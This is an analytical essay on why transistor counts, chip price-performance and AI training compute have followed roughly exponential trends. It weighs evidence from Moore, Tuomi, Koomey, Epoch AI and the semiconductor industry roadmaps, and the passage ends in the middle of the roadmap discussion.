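# Why hardware and AI progress follow exponential trends

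## What a steady exponential trend is, and why it needs explaining

A quantity follows an exponential trend when it grows by a constant percentage per unit of time, and many measures of computing have done so, at least roughly, for long periods. The average microprocessor had about 2,300 transistors in 1971 and 58.2 billion in 2021, one doubling every 2.03 years, according to Our World in Data's *Moore's law has accurately predicted the progress in transistor counts*. This pattern is usually called Moore's law, after Intel co-founder Gordon Moore, who observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year and in 1975 revised the pace to every two years. The computation used to train leading language models has grown faster still, about fivefold a year since 2020, according to an estimate in *Trends in AI* by the research institute Epoch AI.

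orthonormal (2011), in *Why are certain trends so precisely exponential?*, a short post on the discussion forum LessWrong, asked what keeps such trends so steady. The prompt was a chart of US economic output since the Civil War, adjusted for inflation, on which a single line of about 3.5% growth a year fits 134 years of data almost perfectly. Moore's law looked like another case of the same thing. Both quantities have many causes, and the causes keep changing. Why, then, should growth hold to one pace for decades instead of wandering between periods with different rates?

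A steady growth rate needs explaining all the more because small differences in the rate compound into large differences in output. Over 134 years, output grows about 50-fold at 3% a year, 100-fold at 3.5%, and 190-fold at 4%. In the comments, orthonormal listed events that ought to have shifted the rate, including the income tax, the rise and fall of the car industry, the First World War and the Cold War. Yet orthonormal noted that averages over decades stayed between 3% and 4%, apart from the Great Depression and the recovery from it.

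Several readers doubted that there was much to explain. The top-voted reply warned of positive bias, since anyone who collects only the trends that look exponential will find exponentials everywhere. Another commenter, Peter Wildeford, plotted the yearly growth rates and found that they varied widely, so 3.5% seemed to be just an average that looks steady over long periods. orthonormal answered that ten-year averages remove the business cycle and still come out near 3.5%, except in the 1930s and 1940s. That seems a fair answer, though it narrows the puzzle to why the yearly variations did not add up to a lasting change in the growth rate.

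### Growth rate, doubling time and the logarithmic scale

In symbols, an exponentially growing quantity follows

$$x(t) = x_0 e^{gt}$$

where $x_0$ is the starting value, $t$ is time and $g$ is the growth rate. The doubling time is the time this quantity takes to double. Setting $e^{gT} = 2$ gives $T = \ln 2 / g$, or about $0.693/g$.

If a quantity doubles every two years, $g$ is 0.693/2, or about 0.347 a year, and each year multiplies the quantity by $e^{0.347}$, which is the square root of two, about 1.41. So the quantity grows about 41% a year (more than 34.7%, because growth compounds within the year). Over twenty years it doubles ten times, which multiplies it by $2^{10}$, or 1,024. The percentage growth stays the same throughout, but the absolute gains get larger. A series that starts at 1 gains 1 in the first two years and 512 in the last two.

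On an ordinary axis, such a curve looks flat for most of its length and then rises steeply. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal ratios, so each step up might mean ten times the last. Taking logarithms turns the formula into $\ln x = \ln x_0 + gt$, a straight line with slope $g$, so a straight line on a logarithmic scale indicates a constant growth rate. Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023) recounts that Moore drew his first chart this way, with only a handful of data points.

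On a logarithmic chart that spans ten doublings, an error by a factor of two takes up only a tenth of the height, so it is easy to overlook. Some disagreements about "exponential" technology come down to how much deviation from a steady exponential people allow. In *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, Muehlhauser and Rieber (2014) traced a quarrel between the futurist Ray Kurzweil and his critic Ilkka Tuomi to this difference. They found that Tuomi used "exponential" in the strict sense, while Kurzweil used it very loosely and took Tuomi's criticism for a claim that progress had been linear.

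An S-curve grows almost exponentially at first, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. If $y$ is the share of the ceiling reached, pure exponential growth obeys $dy/dt = ky$, while the simplest S-curve, the logistic, obeys $dy/dt = ky(1-y)$. The extra factor has little effect early on. The S-curve grows at 99% of the exponential rate when it is at 1% of the ceiling, at 90% when it is at 10%, and at half the rate when it is halfway there. It is therefore hard to tell the two curves apart from early data.

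Every exponential trend must end, since nothing physical grows forever, but that fact alone doesn't tell us when. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* argues against treating it as a reason to expect a slowdown soon. Epidemiologists can forecast when an epidemic's S-curve will bend if they know how fast the disease spreads and how many people can catch it. Without that kind of knowledge, solar power forecasters predicted year after year that deployment would level out, and it kept growing at the same rate. The essay also describes the airspeed record, which rose as better types of engine replaced those that had reached their limits, until it stuck at around 3,500 km/h. A long run of growth can thus be a series of S-curves, but we then need to explain why they combine into a steady exponential.

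### Chips, training runs and test scores

The phrase "exponential progress in AI" covers at least three trends, and an explanation of one may not explain another.

Hardware performance is the oldest of these trends. It includes the number of transistors on a chip and price-performance, which is the number of computing operations per second that a dollar buys. Epoch AI estimates that the price-performance of AI chips has grown 49% a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. Engineers and factories produce this trend, within physical limits.

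Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is an input, and companies decide how much of it to buy. Its fivefold yearly growth means it doubles every 5.2 months, far faster than chips improve, largely because the cost of training runs has also grown, by about 3.5-fold a year according to the same page. Multiplying 3.5 by the 1.49 from better chips gives 5.2, close to the observed fivefold. The match is rough because the figures cover different periods, but on a logarithmic scale roughly three-quarters of the growth in training compute comes from spending, so even a complete theory of Moore's law would leave most of it unexplained.

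Capability scores, which record how well finished models do on tests, raise a different problem, because the shape of the curve depends on the measure used. Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number, has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, which is linear growth. The evaluation organisation METR instead measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled human would need, that the model completes with 50% probability. GPT-4's time horizon was about four minutes. AI models' time horizons have risen exponentially, and *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reproduces METR's chart and confirms this. Much the same models therefore show linear growth on one scale and exponential growth on the other. One reason to prefer hours is that they have a natural zero, which index points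 lack, but that doesn't settle whether a model with twice the time horizon is twice as capable.

Even the exponential in hours is disputed. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) presents an S-curve model that fits METR's data with less error than METR's exponential and projects a plateau in the near future. However, the S-curve model has more parameters, which makes a close fit easier. Astral Codex Ten lists forecasts that predicted a plateau too soon, and ranks an early-2026 forecast for this same series as the worst of them because of the next model's result.

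### The form of the curve and its rate

The trend raises two questions. The first is why it is exponential, growing by a constant percentage a year, when progress might have been linear, accelerating or irregular. The second is why the rate is 41% a year and not, for example, 4%. The blog Nintil quotes Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, asking both why the curve of US output is so smooth and what determines its slope. An answer to one question can easily be mistaken for an answer to the other.

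Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, treat exponential improvement as common to every technology, a "Generalized Moore's Law", but find that the rates differ enormously. They sorted about 97% of US patents into 1,757 technologies and estimated yearly improvement from 1.9%, for devices that remove hair and wrinkles, to 228.8%, for managing client-server networks. The extremes deserve caution because these are predictions from the position of a technology's patents in the citation network, and good direct measurements exist for only about 30 technologies. For technologies with measured records, Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, give a range of 3% to 65% a year, far below the top estimate. Performance doubles in about 23 years at the bottom of that range and in under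 a year and a half at the top.

The claim that every technology follows an exponential trend is probably also too strong. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) compares three sources of energy. The price of a watt of solar capacity fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013. The price of nuclear electricity generally rose, by a factor of two or three. The price of coal has moved up and down within a factor of about three over 150 years, with no long-term trend. Calling that an exponential with a rate of zero would add no information.

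Basnet and Magee's model explains the exponential form of progress separately from its rate. Inventors make new ideas by combining old ones, so the stock of ideas grows in proportion to its size, which makes the growth exponential. The rate in a given technology depends on how many other parts of a device an engineer disturbs by changing one part, and on the physical law that relates performance to some design dimension. If the dimension $s$ improves exponentially at rate $k$ and performance varies as $s^A$, then performance grows at rate $Ak$, so the scaling law changes the rate of growth but not its exponential form.

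*Stories for exponential growth* (VipulNaik, 2014), a follow-up to the 2011 discussion, argues that industry roadmaps can make progress more regular by coordinating companies, but cannot be the root cause of exponential growth or of its pace. It reasons that an industry able to dictate its progress by writing a roadmap could have written a faster one.

Different causes can produce the same exponential curve. Every such curve satisfies $dx/dt = gx$, which means that its rate of change is proportional to its current level. Bacteria follow this equation because each one splits in two, so more bacteria cause more growth. A budget that a government raises by 5% every year also follows it, but without any feedback. VipulNaik gives an example closer to engineering, in which performance is the product of four factors and engineers improve one of them by 5% each year. Performance then rises 5% a year,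 as long as each improvement is no harder to find than the last. He thinks this can explain growth that is very roughly exponential but doubts that it can explain a precise fit, because the difficulty of successive steps is unlikely to stay constant.

### What happens after a shock

How a series behaves after a shock can help explain what causes its trend. Imagine an economy that grows 3.5% a year and loses 20% of its output in a slump. It might resume growing at 3.5% from the lower level, in which case it will still be 20% below its old path decades later. Statisticians call this a random walk with drift, a series that grows at a steady average rate but never makes up for past shocks. Or the economy might show trend reversion, growing faster than usual, at about 5.8% a year for ten years, until it is back on its old path.

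Farmer and Lafond write the two possibilities in terms of $y_t$, the logarithm of a technology's cost in year $t$. The random walk is

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

where $\mu$ is the average yearly change and $n_t$ is the year's shock. Each year starts from wherever the last one ended, so the current value contains the sum of all shocks so far. The trend-reverting version is $y_t = y_0 + \mu t + e_t$, in which only the current year's disturbance $e_t$ appears and earlier ones leave no trace. Forecasters have reason to care which is right. The margin of error around a forecast keeps a constant width for a series that reverts and widens with time for one that does not, as the documentation of the software company MathWorks explains.

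In the 2011 thread, a commenter called Pavitra applied this distinction to another reader's proposal that output grows exponentially because growth depends on current output, as with bacteria. Pavitra replied that if this were the only cause, noise should accumulate as a random walk. A shock that shrank the economy would leave it less to grow from, so the loss would be permanent. Yet after the Great Depression, US output returned to about where it would have been without the interruption.

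This is a good argument against pure self-feeding growth, but it rests on only one slump and one recovery. A third commenter suggested that population sets the long-run trend, since the Depression cut output without greatly changing the number of people. VipulNaik treated this as an example of a hidden variable that grows exponentially while the visible one follows it, but he also described the economic literature on whether output returns to trend as huge and inconclusive.

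For technology, the evidence leans toward a random walk rather than a fixed trend line. Farmer and Lafond tested forecasts from both on the historical costs of 53 technologies, and the random walk predicted more accurately on average, especially over short periods. Most of the individual records were too short for a formal test to decide between the two.

A series that never corrects its errors can still look straight on a logarithmic chart, largely because fast growth hides them. Suppose a quantity doubles every two years and takes a random shock of about 10% each year. After 25 years it has doubled twelve and a half times. The shocks partly cancel, and have typically pushed it off its expected path by a factor of about 1.6. That is less than three-quarters of one doubling, which is barely visible on the chart. A straight-looking line is therefore weak evidence that a series growing as fast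 as Moore's law returns to its trend after a shock. US output grows a tenth as fast, so the same shocks would be much easier to see, and its straight line is stronger evidence of a return to trend.

There are four main explanations, and more than one may be true. Companies may treat the trend as a target and adjust their effort when they fall behind or get ahead (one reply in 2011 was that Intel works to keep the trend going). Engineers and customers may judge improvement by ratios, so steps that feel equal to them are equal percentage gains. Progress may make further progress easier, as when faster computers help engineers design the next ones, or when manufacturers learn to cut costs as they produce more. Or the trend may be steady because effort keeps rising steadily, with more researchers and more money each year producing the same percentage gain. Sceptics think there is less to explain,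 because people remember the trends that stayed exponential and forget the ones that didn't. Muehlhauser and Rieber show that processor clock speed, for example, left its exponential path in 2004.

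## How well exponential curves fit hardware and training compute

Moore's law, the best known of these exponential trends, began in 1965 with a graph of only five points. They ran from a one-transistor chip of 1959 to a circuit still under development, and the number of components roughly doubled each year. Moore extended the line by ten years and predicted chips with 65,000 components in 1975, which is about what sixteen yearly doublings from a single component would give.

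*The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, Tuomi's 2002 critique, points to a second set of figures in Moore's article. Moore's claim was about the chip with the lowest cost per component. Adding components spreads a chip's cost over more of them, but beyond some number, defects ruin so many chips that the cost per component rises. Moore estimated that this cost was lowest at about 10 components per chip in 1962 and about 50 in 1965. Those figures imply a doubling every 15 or 16 months, which would have given about 11,000 components in 1975, a sixth of the number he predicted. Both figures are approximate, so they don't show that Moore's yearly doubling was wrong, but they do show how little the early data constrained a ten-year forecast.

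In 1975 Moore attributed the growth in components per chip since 1959 to three sources. Chips had become about 20 times larger in area, and finer lines had packed components about 32 times more densely, which together make a factor of 640. He thought the remaining factor of about 100 came from clever circuit design, which designers had nearly exhausted as a source of gains. He therefore revised his forecast and expected the number of components to double only every two years by the end of the decade. He had counted on a few more years of gains from a new kind of memory chip, the charge-coupled device, but it proved too sensitive to natural background radiation, and the slowdown came almost at once.

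### Energy efficiency and price-performance

Koomey's law is a similar trend in energy efficiency. In 2010 Jonathan Koomey reported that the number of computations per joule had doubled every 1.57 years for about half a century. A straight line fitted to the data on a logarithmic scale had an $R^2$ above 0.98. In 2016 Koomey and Samuel Naffziger found that the doubling time after 2000 was about 2.6 years. Efficiency rises about 83-fold in a decade at the first rate and about 14-fold at the second. The single line therefore still seemed to fit well in 2010, even though growth had been slower for most of a decade.

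$R^2$ did not reveal the change because it compares the errors with the total spread of the data. Fifty years at 1.57 years per doubling is 32 doublings, or growth by a factor of about four billion, and almost any error looks small by comparison. If the measurements are spread evenly over the period, an $R^2$ of 98% is consistent with a typical error of a factor of about 2.5. So a high $R^2$ on a chart like this is good evidence that a quantity grew enormously and roughly exponentially, but weak evidence that its growth rate stayed the same.

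Epoch AI's current series on the price-performance of AI chips covers only twelve quarters, from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. For each quarter it computes

$$\text{performance per dollar} = \frac{\sum_i p_i n_i}{\sum_i c_i n_i}$$

where $n_i$ is the number of chips of type $i$ sold, $p_i$ is the peak performance of one such chip and $c_i$ is its price in 2025 dollars. Chips that sell widely thus count for more. The result rose from about $5.6 \times 10^{11}$ to $1.4 \times 10^{12}$ bit-operations per second per dollar (operations multiplied by the number of bits each one handles). An exponential fitted to the twelve quarters gives the 49% yearly growth already mentioned, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%, or a doubling time between 1.4 and 2.3 years.

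Growth was uneven within those three years. Price-performance rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's newer generation of chips. Still, the 49% annual rate for the whole period matches a longer comparison. Epoch finds that Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 but delivers roughly 200 times the performance, so a dollar buys about 37 times more performance. Over nine years, that is also 49% a year. Two chips are weak evidence of a trend, and the exact match is surely luck, but the comparison suggests that uneven growth can average out to a fairly steady rate over a decade.

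The series uses the peak performance on each chip's specification sheet, which real workloads seldom reach. It also values Google's and Amazon's chips at what those companies pay their manufacturing partners, which is less than an outside buyer would pay. Performance per chip makes progress look even better because it ignores price and energy use. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) argues that gains in graphics processors, the chips that train most AI models, have generally come with higher prices and greater energy use, unlike gains in ordinary processors in the late twentieth century. Its example is Nvidia's B300, which draws 2.2 to 3.1 times as much power as the top server processors of 2025 and costs almost five times as much.

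### Training compute

OpenAI published the first widely quoted estimate for training compute in 2018. As quoted by AI Impacts, a research group that collects evidence on AI forecasting, OpenAI reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012. Doubling every 18 months would have produced a 12-fold increase over that period. The fitted line doubled every 3.43 months, or grew about 11-fold a year.

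The growth rate OpenAI estimated did not last. Epoch AI's 2022 paper *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* notes that the estimate rested on only about 15 models. Epoch AI later analysed three times as much data as in its 2022 paper, covering 333 notable models released between 2010 and May 2024. Models count as notable for reasons such as a highly cited paper, a record on a recognised benchmark or many users. Training compute for these models grew 4.1-fold a year (90% confidence interval 3.7 to 4.6), doubling about every six months. Six more years at OpenAI's rate would have multiplied training compute by about two million, whereas six years at 4.2-fold a year, Epoch AI's rate for the largest models since 2018, multiply it by about 5,500.

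The rate also depends on which models one counts:

| Models | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× | 3.7–4.6× |
| Ten largest at time of release | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3× | 4.9–5.7× |
| Ten largest, recent years | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2× | 3.6–4.9× |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5× | 7.4–12.2× |

Training compute for language models grew so fast partly because it started low. Around 2020, language models caught up with the largest AI models of any kind, and compute growth for the ten largest language models then slowed to about fivefold a year. Epoch summarizes the overall trend as "4-5x/year". That is fair for recent years, but choosing different models or years from the same database can produce a steeper or flatter trend.

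### Testing for a bend in the curve

Epoch also tested whether a plain exponential, which is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, fit the data better than three alternatives. In the first, which Epoch calls a discrete acceleration, the line has a kink at some date, where growth changes from one constant rate to another. The second allows a break, where the line may also jump up or down at that date. The third is hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising, so the curve bends upward even on a logarithmic scale and would reach infinity at a finite date.

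A line with a kink or a break can never fit worse than a straight line, since it can always copy one. A fair comparison therefore has to charge for the extra freedom. The Bayesian information criterion does so with the formula

$$\text{BIC} = k \ln n - 2 \ln \hat{L}$$

where $k$ is the number of values a model has to estimate, $n$ is the number of data points and $\hat{L}$ is the probability of the data under the best version of the model. The lower score wins. With 333 data points, each additional value costs about 5.8 points, which the model must earn back through a closer fit.

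For notable models, the plain exponential had the best score. Hyperbolic growth came within 2.7 points of it, the kink within 6.2 and the break within 9.5. To check whether the ranking depended on a few influential models, Epoch drew 1,000 random samples from the data and refitted every curve. The break beat the plain exponential in 46% of the samples, the kink in 42% and hyperbolic growth in 24%. Epoch also fitted each curve to nine-tenths of the data and used it to predict the rest. The average squared errors were almost identical, ranging from 3.24 for hyperbolic growth to 3.28 for the break.

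None of the alternatives was robustly better than the plain exponential, but the data don't clearly support the exponential either, because notable models scatter too widely to separate the candidates. If those errors are in powers of ten, as the width of the confidence interval on the growth rate suggests, a typical model lies a factor of about 60 from the line. The data also barely constrain the kink model, in which the kink could fall anywhere between late 2013 and late 2023 and growth after it could be anywhere from 3.9-fold to 107,494-fold a year. The upper figure is absurd, and presumably comes from samples in which a handful of recent models determine the whole slope.

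For the ten largest models at any time, the kink and the break both fit better than the plain exponential in all 1,000 samples, with scores 38 and 44 points lower, while hyperbolic growth fit far worse. Growth at the frontier slowed around 2018. Epoch worried that two game-playing systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, might have caused this result, because they used unusually large amounts of compute for their time, mostly to generate games. Leaving them out halved the advantage of the kink and the break, but both still fit better than the plain exponential in every sample.

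Epoch suggests, though it isn't confident, that researchers before 2018 ran small experiments relative to the hardware available, so they could scale up quickly by using more of it. Beyond about $10^{22}$ operations, they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips, and growth slowed. If this is right, the fast early growth was partly a one-off catch-up, and OpenAI happened to measure it at its height.

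### The newest estimates

Later figures fall in the same range. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives 4.1-fold annual growth in training compute since 2010 for the most notable models. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* gives 4.4-fold, with most of the growth coming from increased spending. For frontier language models since 2020, Epoch AI estimates fivefold annual growth, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. The largest training run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations.

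Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and the companies behind the closed frontier models of 2026 have not published their training compute. No reliable outside estimates exist either, so nobody can check whether the most recent models still follow the trend. Even for somewhat older models, the estimates can be very uncertain. Epoch AI marks its figure for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, $1.5 \times 10^{26}$, as speculative. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch had little to go on except comments that training cost a few tens of millions of dollars, and the top of its range is nine times the bottom.

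Chip sales give some indirect evidence. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold a year in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since, according to Epoch AI. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year while chip sales grow 2.5-fold, the largest run must double its share of new computing power each year or train for longer. That can continue for some years, but not indefinitely.

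### The case that Moore's law was never one exponential

Tuomi argues that Moore's law has no end in sight because it never accurately described the chip industry.

Tuomi's simplest test uses the list of processors on Intel's website, from the 4004 of 1971, with 2,250 transistors, to the Pentium 4 of 2000, with 42 million. A doubling every 18 months, the version of Moore's law most people quoted at the time, would have given the Pentium 4 about 1.4 billion more transistors than it had. A doubling every two years overshoots by only about 10 million. Tuomi also fitted an exponential to the list. The Pentium II of 1997, with 7.5 million transistors, fell about five million short of that curve, but this error takes up only about 5% of the height of a logarithmic chart of the whole period.

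When Tuomi plotted nearly all of Intel's processors rather than one per generation, he found three different growth rates. Transistor counts doubled about every 22 months in the first decade (46% a year), every 33 months after the 80386 appeared in the 1980s (29%), and every 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II (17%). Counts then rose sharply, largely because Intel moved memory onto the processor chip. One version of its Celeron processor had 7.5 million transistors, and a version released a couple of months later had 19 million because of the added memory. It is debatable whether adding memory is the same kind of progress as fitting in more logic circuits.

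Other measures were less regular still. The speed of Intel's processors, in millions of instructions per second, stopped rising for about three and a half years after 1982. An index of memory chip prices fell 41% a year in the late 1970s but only 19% a year from 1986 to 1996. Quality-adjusted microprocessor prices fell 12% in 1988 and 66% in 1995. For personal computers in the late 1990s, estimates ranged from rising prices to declines of over 30% a year, depending on how economists adjusted for quality.

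Anyone drawing a chart also has to decide which chips to plot and what date to give each one. Tuomi gives the example of a 16-kilobit memory chip that was available in 1976 but whose sales peaked around 1983. With a doubling every two years, that seven-year difference changes the apparent level of technology by a factor of 11. Most charts of Moore's law don't indicate which date they use.

The definition of Moore's law also changed. In 1965 it described the chip with the lowest cost per component, and Moore's argument for it was economic, because integrated circuits still had to compete with circuits assembled from separate parts. In 1975 he plotted the most complex chips that anyone could make and attributed the growth to technical improvements. When he published the curve again in 1979, he labelled it a limit, and most of Intel's chips were between 10 and 1,000 times below it.

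By the early 1980s people understood Moore's law mainly as a rule about memory chips, which engineers could pack more densely than any other chip because they consist of the same small cell repeated many times. Charts of the law omitted microprocessors for a while, when they would have fallen below the line, and included them again as they became more important to the industry. Later versions of the law were about processing power or price. Moore attributed the familiar figure of 18 months to a colleague at Intel, who had combined the two-year doubling with rising clock speeds. On this account, Moore's law is a series of different predictions, each adjusted to the industry at the time, though it looks like a single accurate one.

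Moore's own success in 1975 depended on such choices. He presented a 16-kilobit memory chip as evidence that his forecast of 65,000 components had come true. Tuomi points out that Moore's chart placed the chip at about 32,000 components, while his calculations treated it as having 64,000. Intel's 8080 microprocessor, which Tuomi dates to the same year, had 4,500 transistors. The forecast was therefore too high by a factor of about 2 for the memory chip and 14 for the microprocessor. For the memory chip, the error still seems remarkably small to me, given that Moore had predicted a thousandfold increase over ten years.

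Tuomi objected that the growth rate kept changing. According to Muehlhauser and Rieber, Kurzweil responded by arguing against linear progress, which Tuomi had not claimed. His reply does not address changes in the growth rate, but it decisively rules out linear progress. If Intel had kept adding transistors at the pace of the early 1970s, a processor in 2000 would have had about 20,000 of them instead of 42 million.

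Tuomi's test also has a weakness, because it includes nearly every Intel processor, while Moore's 1975 prediction was about the most complex chips. Intel kept releasing new versions of cheaper and older designs, and including them tends to flatten the trend within a product family. Between the first and last chips on Intel's list, the doubling time was 24.5 months, very close to the two years Moore had predicted. Tuomi shows that growth was uneven from one period to the next, but "never valid" is too strong a description of the two-year doubling as a long-run average.

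### Has progress been faster than exponential?

Some people think growth has been faster than exponential. Nagy and colleagues (2011) studied six long series on storing, transmitting and processing information, most of which reach back to the nineteenth century. They rejected a constant growth rate for all six but could not reject growth with a shrinking doubling time, which curves upward on a logarithmic scale.

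A later version of the argument, from 2023, starts from Kurzweil's chart of computing per dollar since 1900, much of which predates the microchip. On a curve fitted to that chart, the effective doubling time was about 0.93 years by 2023, and falling. On this view, the usual estimates of two or three years would be too pessimistic because they cover only one type of hardware. Each type follows its own S-curve, and the long-run trend speeds up as new types replace old ones. Computing would become about 1,000 times cheaper by 2030 on the upward-curving trend, compared with about 10 times cheaper on the ordinary one.

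The curve behind the 1,000-fold figure was fitted by eye, and nobody has offered a strong theoretical reason for choosing it. The recent data points also aren't directly comparable with the older ones. Modern AI chips do many of their calculations on 8-bit numbers, which need much less circuitry than the 32-bit numbers used in older benchmarks, so part of the apparent gain comes from calculating at lower precision.

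If price-performance doubled every 0.93 years, it would have risen nearly eightfold between early 2023 and late 2025, but Epoch's series shows a 2.5-fold gain. This rough comparison isn't quite fair to the faster curve, because Epoch measures the average chip that customers bought, at Nvidia's high prices, rather than the best value on the market. I'd still call it evidence against that curve.

Whether growth in training compute seems to be speeding up or slowing down depends on how far back the record goes. Training compute grew far more slowly before 2010 than after, so a long record suggests acceleration, which Epoch says it cannot rule out. But growth slowed for the largest models after 2018, which makes a shorter record suggest a slowdown.

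### Why early data cannot reveal a ceiling

The same data could also be the early part of an S-curve. Suppose a quantity follows a logistic curve and has reached a share $y$ of its ceiling. If we extend its early exponential growth to the same date, the projection is too high by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1-y}$$

The projection is only 11% too high at 10% of the ceiling, and 67% too high at 40%, which is about as far as the Pentium II fell from Tuomi's fitted curve. At half the ceiling, the projection is twice the actual value. Scatter in real data can easily hide a gap of that size, even though only one doubling remains before growth stops.

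Averaging over many chips or models would let us detect the gap somewhat earlier, but we still couldn't locate the ceiling, because before the bend a ceiling ten times higher gives almost the same curve. This is why a few new data points tend to change the estimated ceiling of a fitted S-curve by a large amount.

### How much regularity survives

The best answer to the charge that people choose and redefine the data to fit the curve is a forecast that comes true, and Moore's law has forecast surprisingly well. Tuomi wrote in 2002 that it was becoming an increasingly misleading guide to the future, but transistor counts rose from 42 million in the Pentium 4 in 2000 to an average of 58.2 billion in 2021, a doubling time of 2.01 years. The two figures come from different sources and describe different kinds of processor, but an error of a factor of two in either would change the doubling time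 by only about 10%.

The record for training compute is shorter. Epoch shows that growth of four- or fivefold a year from GPT-3 in 2020 would have led to roughly the compute of GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Epoch estimated the growth rate from data that included those models. Forecasters in 2020 would have found yearly growth rates between 3.2-fold and 6.9-fold, depending on the models they counted. Those rates give between $2 \times 10^{25}$ and $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations for December 2023, when Gemini Ultra appeared. Epoch's estimate for Gemini Ultra, $5 \times 10^{25}$, is within that range, but the top of the range is 15 times the bottom.

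Grok 4 is a better test because it came after Epoch's data ended. If training compute grew four- or fivefold a year from Gemini Ultra, it would reach between $4.5$ and $6.5 \times 10^{26}$ operations by July 2025, when Grok 4 was released. The estimate for Grok 4 is $5 \times 10^{26}$. This is only one model, and its compute is an estimate, but the prediction could easily have been wrong.

The growth rates have changed, but not by much given how far the quantities have risen. Measured as the slope on a logarithmic scale, the growth rate fell by half for components per chip in the 1970s, by about 40% for computations per joule after 2000, and by roughly a quarter for the ten largest AI models. The last figure is only approximate because it compares the years before mid-2020 with those since 2018, and these periods overlap. Growth rates vary much more over a year or two, as when price-performance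 growth jumped from 6% to about 100% a year. An explanation of these trends therefore has to account for why growth rates that vary so much in the short run have stayed within about a factor of two of each other over decades.

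## Deliberate targets: companies that aim for the line

Gordon Moore thought his law held partly because people worked to make it hold. In a 1997 interview, Scientific American's *Gordon E. Moore*, he said it had in one respect become "a self-fulfilling prophecy". Chip companies knew they had to stay on the curve to remain competitive, so they put in the effort. He thought knowing the pattern had especially helped Japanese companies, whose top-down planning didn't suit an industry that had seemed to move in more or less random directions. Once they understood that each generation of memory chip held four times as many bits as the last, they could work out the next target as well as anyone else.

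In *Moore's Law at 40*, Moore (2006) writes that the industry did not analyse its pace at first, and only later recognised the pattern and deliberately tried to continue it. A target therefore can't explain why the number of components on a chip doubled every year in the early 1960s, before Moore had published anything about the trend. Other exponential trends also began before anyone aimed at them. But having a target might explain why growth continued so steadily afterwards.

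Moore also explained why companies had to keep up. He wrote that they were in effect selling real estate, at a price that had stayed near a billion dollars an acre for as long as he had been in the business. A company one generation behind needs about twice as much silicon to make the same chip, but has to sell it at its rivals' price. Its chips also perform worse, a combination Moore called "competitively catastrophic".

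### How the roadmaps worked

The industry began writing down its targets in the late 1980s. Garcia (1997), in *Introduction to Technology Roadmapping*, defines a roadmap as a plan in which an industry agrees on performance targets, on milestones and alternative technologies for reaching them, and on a path for research.

The basic unit of the semiconductor roadmaps was the node, a generation of manufacturing technology. According to the economist Flamm (2017), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, each new node made the smallest feature that a factory could reliably print about 30% smaller. Since 0.7 × 0.7 is 0.49, each transistor then took up half the area, and twice as many fitted on the same piece of silicon. The effect on cost follows from

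$$\frac{\text{cost}}{\text{transistor}} = \frac{\text{processing cost}}{\text{area of silicon}} \times \frac{\text{area of silicon}}{\text{transistor}}$$

Over long periods the first factor rose only slowly, largely because factories moved to larger wafers, the discs of silicon from which they cut chips. If that factor stays constant, each node halves the cost of a transistor. A new node every three years lowers the cost by 21% a year, and a new node every two years by 29%. Each node was a step of roughly the same size, so the date of the next node determined how fast the cost fell.

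Spencer and Seidel (2004), in *International Technology Roadmaps*, describe how the process of setting these dates grew out of workshops that began in 1987, when a group of about 20 planners was preparing SEMATECH, a research consortium of American chip makers. In November 1992 the Semiconductor Industry Association brought about 200 people from companies, universities and government to Irving, Texas, for three days, with Moore as general chair. Eleven working groups, on subjects from lithography (printing circuit patterns onto silicon) to packaging, drew up requirements for the next 15 years. The main targets included these:

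| Start of production | Smallest feature (µm) | Bits per DRAM chip | DRAM chip area (mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 0.5 | 16 million | 132 |
| 1995 | 0.35 | 64 million | 200 |
| 1998 | 0.25 | 256 million | 320 |
| 2001 | 0.18 | 1 billion | 500 |
| 2004 | 0.12 | 4 billion | 700 |
| 2007 | 0.10 | 16 billion | 1,000 |

The target for DRAM, the standard kind of computer memory, was to quadruple capacity every three years, or double it every 18 months. Between 1992 and 1995, smaller features were expected to roughly double the density, and larger chips to multiply capacity by another 1.5. Together these would increase capacity about 3.1 times, so designers had to find the remaining factor of 1.3 by using the space on the chip better.

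The working groups turned each row of the table into requirements for suppliers. Makers of lithography machines needed the dates most, because a new machine takes years to develop. The 1992 plan also allotted 35% of the cost of processing a wafer to lithography, 25% to metal layers and etching, 20% to cleaning, 15% to furnaces and ion implantation, and 5% to measurement. The lithography group had to check its plans with the groups for wiring and materials, and the meeting alternated between separate and joint sessions until the groups agreed.

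The targets sometimes left the method open. In the late 1980s the planners listed X-rays as one option for printing 0.35 µm features. The 1992 roadmap called for production at that size to start in 1995, but the industry did not decide until 1994 to extend its existing ultraviolet technology to reach it.

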